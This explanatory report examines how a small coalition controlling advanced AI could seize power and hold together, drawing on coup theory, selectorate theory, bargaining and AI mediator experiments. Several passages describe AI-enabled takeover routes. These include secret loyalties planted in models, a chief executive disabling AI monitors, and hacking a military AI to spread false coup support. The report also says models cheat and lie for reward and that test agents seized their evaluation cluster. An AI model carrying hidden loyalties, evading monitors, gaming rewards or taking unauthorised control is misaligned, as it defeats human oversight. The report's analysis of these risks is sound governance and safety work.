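# How a group that controls advanced AI could hold together and act as one

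## What it means for a group to hold power through AI

AI-enabled power concentration is the prospect of a few people using advanced AI to gain unchecked power over everyone else. A group may well control the strongest systems, such as the leadership of a company, a committee of officials and executives, or the governments of several countries, though writers on the subject mostly picture one person, usually a head of state or the chief executive of an AI company. Unlike a lone ruler, the members of a group have to agree on what they want, decide who gives the AI its instructions, and keep one another from cheating. How well they do this affects whether they can take power and how long they keep it.

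A *coalition* is a small group of people, companies or states that jointly controls and uses advanced AI. Each of them is a *member*. An *outsider* is anyone affected by the coalition's decisions who has no say in them, which in the cases below means nearly everyone alive. A coalition has a *dominant position* when it is so superior militarily, economically or politically that outsiders cannot stop it from doing what it wants.

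That last definition is close to the one that Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, take from the sociologist Max Weber: power is the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even when others resist. Their definition of *extreme* concentration also requires that the powerful severely disempower most people, and that the arrangement become so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. A dominant position need not be entrenched, since a coalition could hold one for a year and then lose it.

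### Why AI could put a few people in charge

Large undertakings have always needed many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak and Amazon needs about 1.5 million, according to *Extreme power concentration*, an introduction to the risk by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. If AI systems can do most of that work, whoever controls them can attempt projects of this size without first persuading a large workforce to go along.

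The first project whose AI systems can do the job of AI researchers could also pull away from its rivals by using those systems to build better ones, which would in turn build better ones still. This is usually called an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how control could narrow further within the leading project if a chief executive or government official demanded exclusive access to the newest systems on grounds of security or productivity.

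A few companies already dominate the supply of AI chips and computing capacity. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

A group that controls advanced AI does not automatically control a country. 80,000 Hours describes three ways it could gain that control: seizing an institution outright, growing so rich that institutions can no longer constrain it, and eroding other people's ability to see what is going on and organise against it. The experts 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about which matters most. These scenarios may never happen, since the intelligence explosion might stall, companies that are behind might catch up, or cheaper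 methods might let many more companies reach the frontier.

### Singletons and decisive strategic advantage

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Bostrom (2005) used the term "singleton" for one possible end point, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers include preventing any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and effectively controlling the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a world democracy, a tyranny, a dominant AI, or a set of global norms with effective enforcement, so it does not require rule by one person.

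A coalition could therefore be a singleton, but both halves of the definition are harder for a group to meet. Three governments might together have more military power than the rest of the world but be unable to agree on how to use it. They would have a dominant position but not a single decision-making agency. If any one of them could turn on the other two, they would also not have dealt with internal threats.

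A *decisive strategic advantage* might produce such an order. Torges (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, defines it as enough of an edge to defeat or dominate everyone else, for instance through vastly superior military technology. A dominant position is a slightly broader concept, since a group could gain one through wealth or political control without any new weapons. Torges counts a group as controlling the future only if it can choose civilisation's long-run direction and nobody can remove it. That includes a group that sets the goals of the AI systems running the world and then steps back. Such a group would have to hold together only until it handed control to those systems.

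### Four forms a coalition could take

The smallest form is a group of insiders at one company. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has written a story in which the chief executive of a fictional company, OpenBrain, gives its AI systems a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person while appearing to serve others. The chief executive acts almost alone, helped by a few submissive employees who do not know the plan. A note to the story describes a group version, in which the chief executive is joined by the chief security officer and the head of alignment, or by a team of devoted junior staff. More conspirators would have access to more of the company's systems and would leave fewer people to blow the whistle. But powerful AI might make human allies unnecessary, and the AI Futures Project observes that many of today's most prominent authoritarian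 regimes look more like one-person takeovers than small-group conspiracies.

Several companies could also act together. In a hypothetical scenario from 80,000 Hours, two American firms, Apex AI and Paradox AI, plan a merger that would give them 60% of the computing power used to train and run US AI systems. The president proposes to block it, but the proposal fails after economic models from a national AI council, which depends on Apex's technology, predict collapse. By 2035 the two firms' executives steer most national decisions, because their systems draft the proposals, evaluate the options and filter what other officials see. The council's systems all run on Apex's architecture and are subtly biased towards Apex, which should worry people at Paradox, though the scenario does not explore this.

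In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a government and a company share power. The US government partly nationalises AI development, and an oversight committee ends up in control, with the company's chief executive as one of several stakeholders. The AI Futures Project considers even this outcome less than desirable because so few people hold so much power.

The largest form joins several states. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists a coalition of countries as a possible first builder of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas. Torges considers a deal between the leaders of the most powerful states, a possibility that earlier accounts of the risk had left out. States might pool their AI in one project, or each might keep its own and divide the gains. Something like the second happens in the OpenBrain story, where China seeks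 to split Earth and space into spheres of influence. Such a split is a truce rather than a coalition unless the parties keep acting together to uphold it.

### The assumption that the AI obeys

Most of this literature assumes that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. *Extreme power concentration*, a LessWrong post that shares its main title with the 80,000 Hours introduction, calls this *operator alignment* and concedes that it is "a tall ask". The rest of this report also assumes operator alignment, because without it the coalition does not hold power through its AI, and how its members get along matters much less.

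The group's control over its AI may well fail. In lectures in November 2026, Christiano argued that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and no available fix is dependable yet. In one of his examples, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computing cluster running their evaluation. Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and formerly led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers build as fast and as easily as they can.

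The AI Futures Project also points to a tension in its own story, which requires AI systems whose goals developers can set but auditors cannot check. If nobody can check the goals, it is hard to see how the developers would know that they had set them correctly. From the outside, a chief executive seizing power with obedient AI looks the same as an AI using a chief executive whom it will later discard, and would-be rulers would have to act without knowing which situation they were in.

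"What the people controlling them intend" is clear enough when one person is in control. But when a coalition of five people is in control and they want different things, somebody has to settle whose intention counts, even if the engineering works perfectly.

### How likely people think it is

Torges estimates that if superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives this century and operator alignment holds, there is about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up in control of the future. If the chance of both conditions holding is 50%, the overall probability drops to about 11% or 12%. The limit of 25 applies to all of a coalition's members combined, and a stricter limit, such as five people, would lower the estimate.

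Heads of government play a part in most of these outcomes. Torges considers two routes the most likely: an autocratic state could pull ahead of democratic ones in AI (2–10%), or the elected leader of a democracy could join forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leaders come to about 8%. They score low mainly because a company's own government can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

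Torges acknowledges that the total is rough. The range for each route comes partly from gut feeling and partly from a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings, and the total is the sum of the midpoints. Almost every route depends on the same input, a 70% chance that a country achieves a decisive strategic advantage, so an error in that figure would shift most of the total. The estimate also leaves out scenarios in which power gradually concentrates in a few hands without anyone deliberately seizing it.

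Members of the AI Futures Project team put the chance of a company's chief executive using AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming no AI takeover happens first. They say the probability is higher if groups count too, but not by how much. Torges's estimate of 8% falls inside that range, but this is weak confirmation because the 8% also covers small groups and rests on different conditions, and both pieces build on Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups. All these numbers are judgements, and there is no track record to check them against because nothing of the kind has ever happened.

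### Why the inside of the group matters

Both estimates come from accounts that mostly treat the group as one actor. Torges writes about individual leaders and says each can stand for the people at the top of an organisation. This simplification is sensible for working out how somebody might overpower everyone else, but it leaves out whether the people at the top would stay on the same side.

There is some reason to doubt that a group controlling advanced AI would hold together. When the founders of OpenAI were arguing over who should control it, Ilya Sutskever warned Elon Musk against creating "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to", in an email that surfaced in later litigation and is quoted by the AI Futures Project. The founders had set up the organisation partly to prevent an AI dictatorship, and they already feared one another. Governments and companies fall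 out too. Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* describes how, in a dispute in late 2025 and early 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the two clashed over AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar said she expects that power struggles inside AI-rich organisations could let some factions dominate others, so that a group which starts out fairly broad may end up as a handful of people.

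There is no settled literature on how a group that controls advanced AI could hold together and act as one. Work on AI provides the scenarios and the technical possibilities. The theory of how small groups hold together comes from older studies of regimes, cartels and alliances, which did not consider AI and may not fully apply.

A toy model of a military junta illustrates that older work. Its four members have powers of 20, 11, 7 and 3. Any subset can eliminate the others if its combined power is greater, and everyone looks ahead and wants to survive. The three weaker members have 21 between them, enough to remove the strongest. But the members with 7 and 3 will refuse, because the one with 11 could then remove them both. Nobody will help the strongest member purge a colleague either. Even if only the weakest is removed, the strongest member's 20 outweighs the other two's combined 18, so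 he could then eliminate whoever helped him. Distrust therefore keeps the four together. But if the strongest member's power rises from 20 to 22, he outweighs the other three combined and can eliminate them all, so the junta collapses. If AI can change the members' relative strength that quickly, a coalition that was stable when it formed may not stay stable, and the weaker members may not notice the change in time.

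## How many people a ruling group needs, and what AI changes

In the junta example, each member's power was a fixed number. A real general's power depends on how many soldiers will follow his orders, and soldiers can refuse. A ruler also relies on other people who can withhold their support. Officials can deliberately work slowly, engineers can resign or talk to a journalist, and taxpayers can stop paying. Dean Ball, whose team at OpenAI studies the concentration of power, points out that states have always maintained their monopoly on force through people whose support somebody had to keep, and have paid for it by taxing other people's wages and output.

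*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have stayed in line with human interests only because they could not thrive without human participation. If so, people could lose much of their protection without anyone plotting to take it away.

Political scientists have long studied how many helpers a ruler needs and what keeps them loyal. They based their answers on armies, legislatures and dictatorships, without AI in mind.

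### Coups as coordination games

Plotters can take over a country with a small part of its army. Singh's *Seizing Power* explains how, drawing on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with people who took part in coups. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, not as a battle that the stronger side wins or an election that the more popular side wins. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes the definition of such a game as a situation in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". Officers do not want to fire on their colleagues or end up on the losing side, so they join whichever side they expect to win.

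Some invented payoffs show how strong this effect can be. Suppose an officer mildly prefers the existing government. Being on the winning side is worth 2 to him if the government survives and 1 if the coup succeeds, while being on the losing side is worth −10 either way. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability q, then joining it is worth 11q − 10 and staying loyal is worth 2 − 12q. He will therefore join once q passes 12/23, or about 52%, even though he would rather the coup failed. When most officers reason like this, a coup will succeed if they expect it to.

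The plotters' main task is to create that belief, which is why they head for the radio station. Singh calls this "making a fact" (see Sutton's 2016 review of the book). In the podcast interview AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report, describes another tactic from Singh's book. The plotters call the top commanders to a meeting and announce that everyone present has agreed to a coup, and nobody objects. He also explains how a tenth of an army can beat the rest. Most of the others may prefer the old government, but asking one another is dangerous, so they cannot find out that they agree.

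Singh's theory does not fit every case. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz notes that the plotters in Turkey in 2016 captured the state broadcaster and still failed. In Ghana in 1967, plotters controlled the messaging but lost when loyal mid-level officers arrested them, which loyalty seems to explain better than coordination. Singh finds that coups led by senior officers succeed more often, perhaps because people believe these officers when they claim victory, but Sutton observes that senior officers may simply command more force. The best case for Singh is the Soviet coup of August 1991, which is hard to explain by military strength because it failed even though all the high-level officers supported it.

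AI could make it easier to convince soldiers that a coup has already succeeded. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of the military takes advice from the same AI system, and a few officers hack it so that it tells everyone the coup has broad support. With autonomous weapons, the plotters might not need to convince anyone, since a robot that obeys one person will do so whoever seems to be winning. Davidson adds in the AXRP interview that 10% of the systems would be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Weapons that did nothing as a safety default would therefore help the plotters.

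### The smallest group that can win

The political scientist William Riker argued in 1962 that politicians form *minimum winning coalitions*, which are just large enough to win, because each extra partner wants a share of the proceeds. If five votes out of nine decide how to divide 100 units, a group of five can take 20 each, while an equal split among all nine would give each about 11.

Riker's reasoning assumes that the size of the prize is fixed, but an extra partner who brings computing power or an army may add more to the prize than he takes. The reasoning also assumes that the group knows how much support is enough. A coalition trying to gain a dominant position could easily misjudge this, and its members might lose their freedom or their lives if it failed, so they would probably want more support than they think they need. Once they have won and feel safe, they no longer need the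 extra partners but still have to give them a share.

### What keeps supporters loyal

Riker's argument addresses how large a group will be, but not why its members would stick with their leader. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues developed selectorate theory to explain this using two quantities. The *selectorate*, S, is everyone with some say in choosing the ruler. The *winning coalition*, W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler must keep to stay in power. A ruler with a small W can buy support with private rewards such as contracts and chances for corruption. When W is large, private rewards must be divided among too many people, so the ruler gets more support for the same spending by providing things that benefit everyone.

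The size of S, the pool from which a ruler draws supporters, also matters. According to *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, supporters are more afraid that the next ruler will exclude them when the pool is large. This makes them more loyal, so the ruler can keep their support while doing less for them.

Suppose a ruler shares 100 units equally among W supporters, so each gets 100/W. A challenger would pick W supporters at random from the S people available. Each current supporter would therefore have a W/S chance of getting 100/W from the challenger, which is worth 100/S on average.

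| | W = 50, S = 10,000 | W = 5, S = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A supporter's share now | 2 | 20 |
| What a supporter expects from a challenger | 0.01 | 10 |
| The least the ruler must pay all supporters together | 0.5 | 50 |

Supporters in the larger group get 200 times what they could expect from a challenger, but those in the smaller group get only twice what they could expect. A smaller group is therefore not automatically more loyal. Loyalty depends on the ratio of S to W, which reflects how easily a new ruler could do without any particular supporter. The last row of the table assumes that the ruler only has to match what each supporter expects from a challenger. On that assumption, a ruler with 50 supporters gives them half a unit in total and keeps the rest, while a ruler with 5 gives them half of everything. LessWrong's *Selectorate theory* lists the theory's rules for rulers, one of which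 is to pay supporters enough that they will not rebel but little enough that they stay dependent.

The example leaves out a lot. A real challenger would not choose at random and could promise places to the people whose defection would matter most, though those people would have reason to doubt the promise. Real supporters also differ in how much they contribute and how hard they are to replace.

The statistical evidence for the theory is less secure than its logic. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, agree that the argument is intuitively appealing but contend that the original tests suffer from omitted variable bias, so some of the effects credited to W may have other causes. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2023), in *Political Life Cycles*, later found that the longer leaders are in power, the fewer benefits they provide and the larger the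 share they hand out as private rewards. The size of the winning coalition still mattered more than time in office. But Smith and Bueno de Mesquita helped create the theory, and their test concerns national leaders. Nobody has tested selectorate theory on a handful of people who control advanced AI, so it is safer to apply the theory's arithmetic to such a group than the effects measured in other settings.

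### Replacing supporters with AI

In an April 2025 Forethought report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove the need for human support. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers to keep them in power. AI systems that outperform experts and can control robots could do these people's work instead. Leaders who made those systems loyal to themselves would no longer need anyone who could refuse to work for them.

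The report estimates that if AI systems use computing power as efficiently as the human brain by 2030, one AI project could run 1 to 10 billion copies. Working around the clock, about five times the hours of a human employee, they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. Strikes and civil disobedience would then have little effect. The ruler could also replace the people who had helped him take power, including his closest allies.

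In selectorate theory's terms, W could fall to one. A large AI workforce would also serve as a huge pool of replacements for any remaining human supporters, which should make them anxious to keep their places, as in the first column of the table. But the theory assumes that a ruler has to replace any supporter who is dropped, and a ruler with enough AI could drop supporters without replacing them.

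Taxpayers would lose influence too. Governments that live off oil or minerals tend to be less accountable to their citizens, and Forethought expects something similar if a government can raise most of its revenue from AI companies. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, which extends selectorate theory to revolutions, provides some support for this. A leader facing a revolt can try to appease people with better public services or restrict their freedom to meet and share information, and the choice depends partly on where the government's money comes from.

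Human supporters also limit what a ruler can do with power. Davidson says in the AXRP interview that would-be autocrats usually have to offer an ideology or a plausible justification to get people to rally behind them and carry out their policies. An autocrat with AI systems that just follow instructions would not need either.

How far AI shrinks a ruler's winning coalition depends on what the AI can do and whom people instruct it to obey. Forethought does not expect systems to be blindly loyal to leaders by default, because governments and armies would face pressure to buy systems that follow the law. But it worries that the rules will be unclear when it matters. In one scenario, a military rushes to deploy robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. Davidson thinks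 that American soldiers would be very unlikely to help a president stage a coup, but that current law might allow the military to program robots to do whatever the president says.

### Group size and secrecy

Human helpers can also give a plan away. Suppose n people know about it and each leaks it independently with probability p. The chance that nobody leaks is then (1−p)^n. At p = 2%, this is 90% for 5 people and 36% for 50. For 50 people to do as well as 5, each person's leak probability would have to be about 0.2%.

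The figure of 2% is only an illustration, and people do not leak independently. An order to harm somebody might drive several members to talk at once. If each person's chance of leaking stays the same, this clustering makes it more likely that nobody leaks, because the leaks are concentrated in fewer cases. But leaders tend to approach the people they trust most first, so later recruits are probably riskier. If the first 5 people each have a 2% chance of leaking and the next 45 each have a 4% chance, the chance of keeping the secret is 14%, compared with 36% if all 50 have a 2% chance.

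AI workers reduce the number of people who have to know about a group's secret plans. Until now it has been nearly impossible to raise a private army in secret, because it takes many people a long time. Forethought argues that if AI could design weapons and run the factories, there might be no human workers left to blow the whistle.

But AI systems can also inform on people. In the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, the story described earlier, AI monitors watch the company's development work and alert human staff to anything suspicious. The chief executive has to disable some of them before he can tamper with the company's models. The employees who give him the access he needs think he is secretly investigating insider threats, but they could still report his unusual request.

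### One leader or several

A lone leader has no accomplices who could leak the plan. But acting alone is not always safest, because each recruit means one fewer potential whistleblower, as the AI Futures Project points out.

Suppose ten employees could notice the plan, and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. A chief executive acting alone would have about an 11% chance of not being reported (0.8^10). If three of the ten joined, and each had only a 2% chance of leaking, that chance would rise to about 20%. But this assumes that all three agree to join. If each had a 20% chance of reporting the approach itself, the advantage would disappear. Recruiting somebody helps only when asking them is safer than leaving them to notice the plan themselves. The chief executive in the story does not dare ask his engineers, so he asks an AI system that never refuses and keeps no logs.

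Today's one-person regimes are weaker evidence than they seem that one person can take power alone. A group may have seized power together before one member pushed the others aside. The regimes that survive may also differ from the many attempts that failed.

One person seems more likely to take over alone if they already command an AI workforce and few other people are left to notice. If different people control the models, the computing power and the armed forces, they will probably have to work together, as a head of government and an AI company do in one of the routes Torges describes. Control is divided this way now, but it could become less divided as AI takes over the work inside each organisation.

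### Who would still be needed

AI does not yet make human supporters unnecessary. Advanced AI needs a steady supply of new chips, a great deal of electricity, and people to build and repair data centres. Robots cannot yet do most of this physical work. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that this could fall below $1 with mass production, but accepts that robots need significant technical progress before they could match people at every task. It also expects militaries to be cautious about autonomous weapons, and says that full automation will not be immediate.

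Institutions can also resist after soldiers have taken the capital. On the AXRP podcast, Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because so many parts of society were unhappy with how it ran the country. Even with guns, the soldiers could not make the country function without other people's cooperation.

These limits matter more for keeping power than for seizing it. Running a country takes millions of people, but coups have succeeded with a few battalions, so Forethought argues that a partly automated army could be enough for a coup. Competition between militaries may also push them to automate sooner than they would like. If a chip supplier stopped deliveries in protest, the chips already in data centres would keep working, so the pressure would build slowly.

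Being needed does not automatically give somebody a say. A single electrician who refuses to work can be replaced. Ten thousand electricians could shut down a data centre by refusing together, but each has to believe that the others will join in, and AI surveillance could make it dangerous to find out whether they would. Soldiers face the same coordination problem. A chip manufacturer or an army with a single command can bargain far more easily than a scattered workforce.

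The heads of such organisations are the people most likely to join a coalition, and they may not be very loyal to it. Suppose a leader needs five of them and nobody else could take their places. Then W and S are both 5, and each member can expect 20 units from the present leader and the same from any challenger.

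## How members could settle on common goals

When a leader cannot replace his partners, any of them can block a plan by refusing to take part, so the coalition needs goals they will all accept. It could recruit people who already want the same things, or members who want different things could strike a bargain. The theory behind both approaches comes from studies of companies, courts and markets. AI research has added a few recent experiments with AI mediators, none of which involved people with real power.

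### Recruiting people who share a conviction

In *Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans*, the management scholar Ouchi (1980) argued that how organisations get people with only partly overlapping goals to cooperate depends on how far those goals differ and how hard it is to measure each person's contribution. When contributions are easy to measure, a market works even among people who don't care about one another's goals, because buyers pay for what they get. When measuring is harder, a bureaucracy can set rules and appoint superiors to check that people follow them. When nobody can judge individual contributions, rules fail too, but a group can still cooperate if its members want the same thing. Ouchi calls such a group a clan. Its members need little monitoring, because anyone who cheated the group would be working against their own goals.

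One example is the large Japanese firm of the time, which hired inexperienced workers, taught them to accept the company's goals as their own, and paid them by length of service and number of dependants. Both of these are much easier to establish than the value of one person's work in a team.

Much of what members would bring to an AI coalition is also hard to measure. Chips are easy to count, but it is hard to judge what a research team's idea was worth or whether a security service shared everything it knew. Insiders at a single AI company seem best placed to rely on shared conviction instead of measurement. Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, uses a corporate research laboratory as an example of work that managers cannot control through rules or output targets, because the value of a discovery may not be clear for decades. Such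 a laboratory recruits a few carefully chosen people who have already learned what to care about through long training.

This kind of unity is slow to build because a clan's traditions are mostly unwritten, and a newcomer needs years to learn them. Ouchi also argues that clans cannot cope with high turnover or a varied membership. Members of Chinese-American and Japanese-American lending societies knew so much about one another that the societies could finance businesses a bank would have thought far too risky, but they strictly limited entry by birth. A coalition that needs a particular chipmaker or general has to admit them whatever they believe. AI might ease the problem by doing the work of subordinates, which would leave fewer people to win over.

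A coalition held together by conviction would probably also be intolerant of dissent. This is an inference from Ouchi, who does not discuss dissent itself but argues that opportunism is especially destructive in a clan, which cannot do the close auditing needed to combat it. If members cannot check whether a doubter is still doing his share, they have a reason to treat the doubt itself as a threat. As Ouchi points out, they may still tolerate very different ways of working as long as everyone agrees on values. But silencing doubts about the goals would make mistakes harder to correct, and a group that rewards displays of conviction will also attract people who are good at faking it. Even sincere agreement may not settle who is in charge, as the OpenAI founders' dispute over control suggests.

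### When the members agree but their votes conflict

People with identical goals can still disagree about facts, and majority voting may then commit the group to contradictory positions. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Suppose three members agree that they should deploy a new model if and only if it is safe and a rival will otherwise catch up. If one member believes both conditions hold, another believes only the first does, and the third believes only the second does, then a majority accepts each condition, yet a majority also votes against deploying.

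| | The model is safe | A rival will catch up unless we deploy | Deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each member's views are consistent, the majority's decisions contradict each other. The coalition has voted that the model is safe and that a rival will catch up, but it has also voted against deploying the model, even though every member agrees that the first two conclusions are enough to justify deployment. If the members wanted to write their agreed goals into an AI, they would first have to decide which of these votes to follow.

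A different voting rule would not necessarily help. List and Pettit proved that no rule can always produce a consistent and complete set of group judgments if it accepts every combination of consistent individual views, gives each person equal weight and treats every proposition alike. In the table, "the model is safe", "a rival will catch up" and "do not deploy" each have exactly two supporters, so under such a rule the group must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is contradictory. Rejecting all three is too, because the group must take a position and so has to accept "deploy", which implies that the model is safe.

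The best remedy for a coalition is probably to vote only on the premises and let the conclusion follow. Here the coalition would deploy, against the wishes of two of its three members. This method can even commit a group to something every member opposes. In another example from List and Pettit, three workers are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Each rejects a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but every premise has majority support, so the group is committed to making it. Members of an AI coalition would have to accept this risk on decisions that could threaten their own safety.

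Members would also be tempted to vote dishonestly. Suppose member B thinks the model is safe but does not want to deploy it. If B falsely votes that it is unsafe, A is the only member who votes that it is safe, and the group does not deploy it. Choosing the premises could also cause trouble, because people disagree about which questions should come first, and List and Pettit see no independent way to tell which ones should.

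The members could instead let one person decide, which keeps the group consistent but leaves everyone else dependent on that person. Or they could require a larger majority. List and Pettit report that a group voting on k connected propositions will avoid contradictions if it accepts only those with more than (k−1)/k of the votes. For the three questions in the table, the threshold is more than two-thirds, which requires all three members to agree, or four members in a group of five. The coalition in the table would then have no position on any of the questions, and if it were racing a rival, that would amount to a decision not to deploy.

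Shared conviction can still help if it reduces members' disagreements to a single line, say from cautious to bold, so that each question splits the line into a yes side and a no side. When the number of members is odd, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, and because that person's views are consistent, the majority's are too. The three members in the table cannot be lined up this way because B and C both oppose deployment, but for opposite reasons.

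Philosophers call a group that forms its own judgments and acts on them a *group agent*, and some regard such groups as agents in their own right. Critics reply that individuals vote strategically to steer the group, as B could, and that treating the group as one agent hides this. Either way, a coalition that wants to be a single decision-making agency, as Bostrom's definition of a singleton requires, cannot follow the majority on every question. The problem also builds up over time. A political party might vote to cut taxes in January and to raise defence spending in June, then find by September that it has to cut other spending or reverse one of its earlier votes.

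### Bargaining over the gains

People who want different things can still work together if each does better inside the coalition than outside it. Suppose two members can gain 100 units by cooperating and can divide them however they like. Their payoffs are linear, meaning that each member values every unit equally. If they fail to agree, each gets only their outside option, which is what they could get without the other.

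In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to this kind of problem, based on conditions that a reasonable bargain should meet. It should waste nothing and treat identical parties identically. The result should not depend on the scale used to measure each party's payoff, or change if the parties lose options they would not have chosen. The only rule that meets all these conditions is to choose the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their outside options. If those options are a and b, and the first member gets x, the product is (x − a)(100 − x − b). It is largest when x = a + (100 − a − b)/2, so each member gets its outside option plus half of what is left.

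| Outside options | Left to divide | Final shares |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 0 | 80 | 60 and 40 |
| 60 and 0 | 40 | 80 and 20 |

Suppose the members agree on a 60/40 split, but the stronger one then makes a private breakthrough that raises its outside option from 20 to 60. The old deal now gives it no more than it could get alone, so it can credibly threaten to leave. A new bargain would give it 80 and cut its partner's share to 20. A member whose private lead grows will therefore want to reopen the deal. The weaker member can foresee this and may demand protection before joining, but the members would then need some way to enforce the deal.

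The formula also gives members a reason to waste effort. Each unit added to a member's outside option raises its share by half a unit, so the member would gain by spending anything less than half a unit to add it, even if the coalition never broke up. Lowering a partner's outside option works equally well. If the stronger member keeps its outside option of 20 but lowers its partner's from 0 to −40, perhaps by threatening to attack if the talks fail, the split is again 80/20.

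Nash's solution is one plausible prediction. Another, from some models where the parties take turns making offers, is that an outside option matters only if it is better than what its holder would get without it. Two equally patient members would then split the gains 50/50 if their outside options were 20 and 0, because 20 is less than 50. If the 20 rose to 60, the split would become 60/40, so a large advantage in outside options would still hurt the weaker member.

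Real members would also be bargaining over several things at once. Suppose two members each divide 100 points between military and economic policy according to how much they care about each. One puts 80 on military policy and 20 on economic policy, and the other does the reverse. If they split both issues down the middle, each gets 50 points. If each gets its way on the issue it cares about more, both get 80. Differences in goals can therefore make a deal easier, while two members who both want sole command have very little to trade.

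To find these trades, the members have to reveal what they care about, but somebody who admits to caring little about economic policy can no longer demand much for giving it up. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* suggests that AI could help. Each party would have an AI delegate, and a neutral AI system would hear private information from all sides and look for deals they would accept. The paper concedes that parties would still sometimes gain by misleading the neutral system, and that the security needed for high-stakes negotiations does not yet exist. It also warns that AI companies could use such tools to collude and that small groups could use them to plot coups.

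### What experiments with AI mediators have found

The best-known test is the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, typically in groups of five. Participants privately wrote their opinions on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election and showed participants the leading statements. They ranked the statements and criticised the winner, and the system wrote revised versions for another vote.

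The researchers compared the machine with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and making one person in each group the mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The human mediators had some training and could earn a generous bonus, but were not professionals.

The process also brought people's views closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side of a question, and that gap grew by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change in 75 other groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. But views converged similarly when a human mediator's statement had won, so the cause may be mediation in general rather than anything specific to AI.

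Minority opinions were fairly well represented. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. However, some disagreements remained. In a separate trial with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, Tessler and colleagues found no change in views on Brexit.

The groups were about the size of a small coalition, but the participants had little at stake. They were discussing public policy, not dividing up power, and endorsing a statement did not commit them to anything. The system ran on versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model far weaker than today's models. A better model would probably write better statements, but it would not remove a member's reasons to lie. A later essay on the Habermas Machine, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, warns that a system that weighs how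 strongly people feel may reward those who exaggerate. The machine uses rankings instead, which people can also misreport.

Hale and Gratch (2026) studied something closer to real bargaining in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*. In their experiment, 164 people played an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey, and an AI model played the buyer. The two sides argued about a refund, two negative reviews and apologies, with an AI mediator, a human mediator or none. The AI mediators were significantly better than the humans at reducing negative emotion and suggested more trade-offs. There was weaker evidence that they also helped the two sides find better joint deals when there was more to gain from trading. The human mediators were again novices, and all the mediators could see both sides' stated priorities, which members of a coalition might well conceal.

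A busy member might prefer to have an AI deliberate for them. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, built a public platform where AI agents do this for absent users. It had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents when they wrote the paper. They compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using two AI models as judges. The platform's voting method produced the most representative statements, but the judges rated them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. Statements from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. One judge found these much less representative than the platform's, while the other found them nearly as representative, so it is unclear how much agreement a group loses by being more specific. If a coalition settles for vague wording, its members may not discover that they disagree until they have to give their AI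 a definite instruction.

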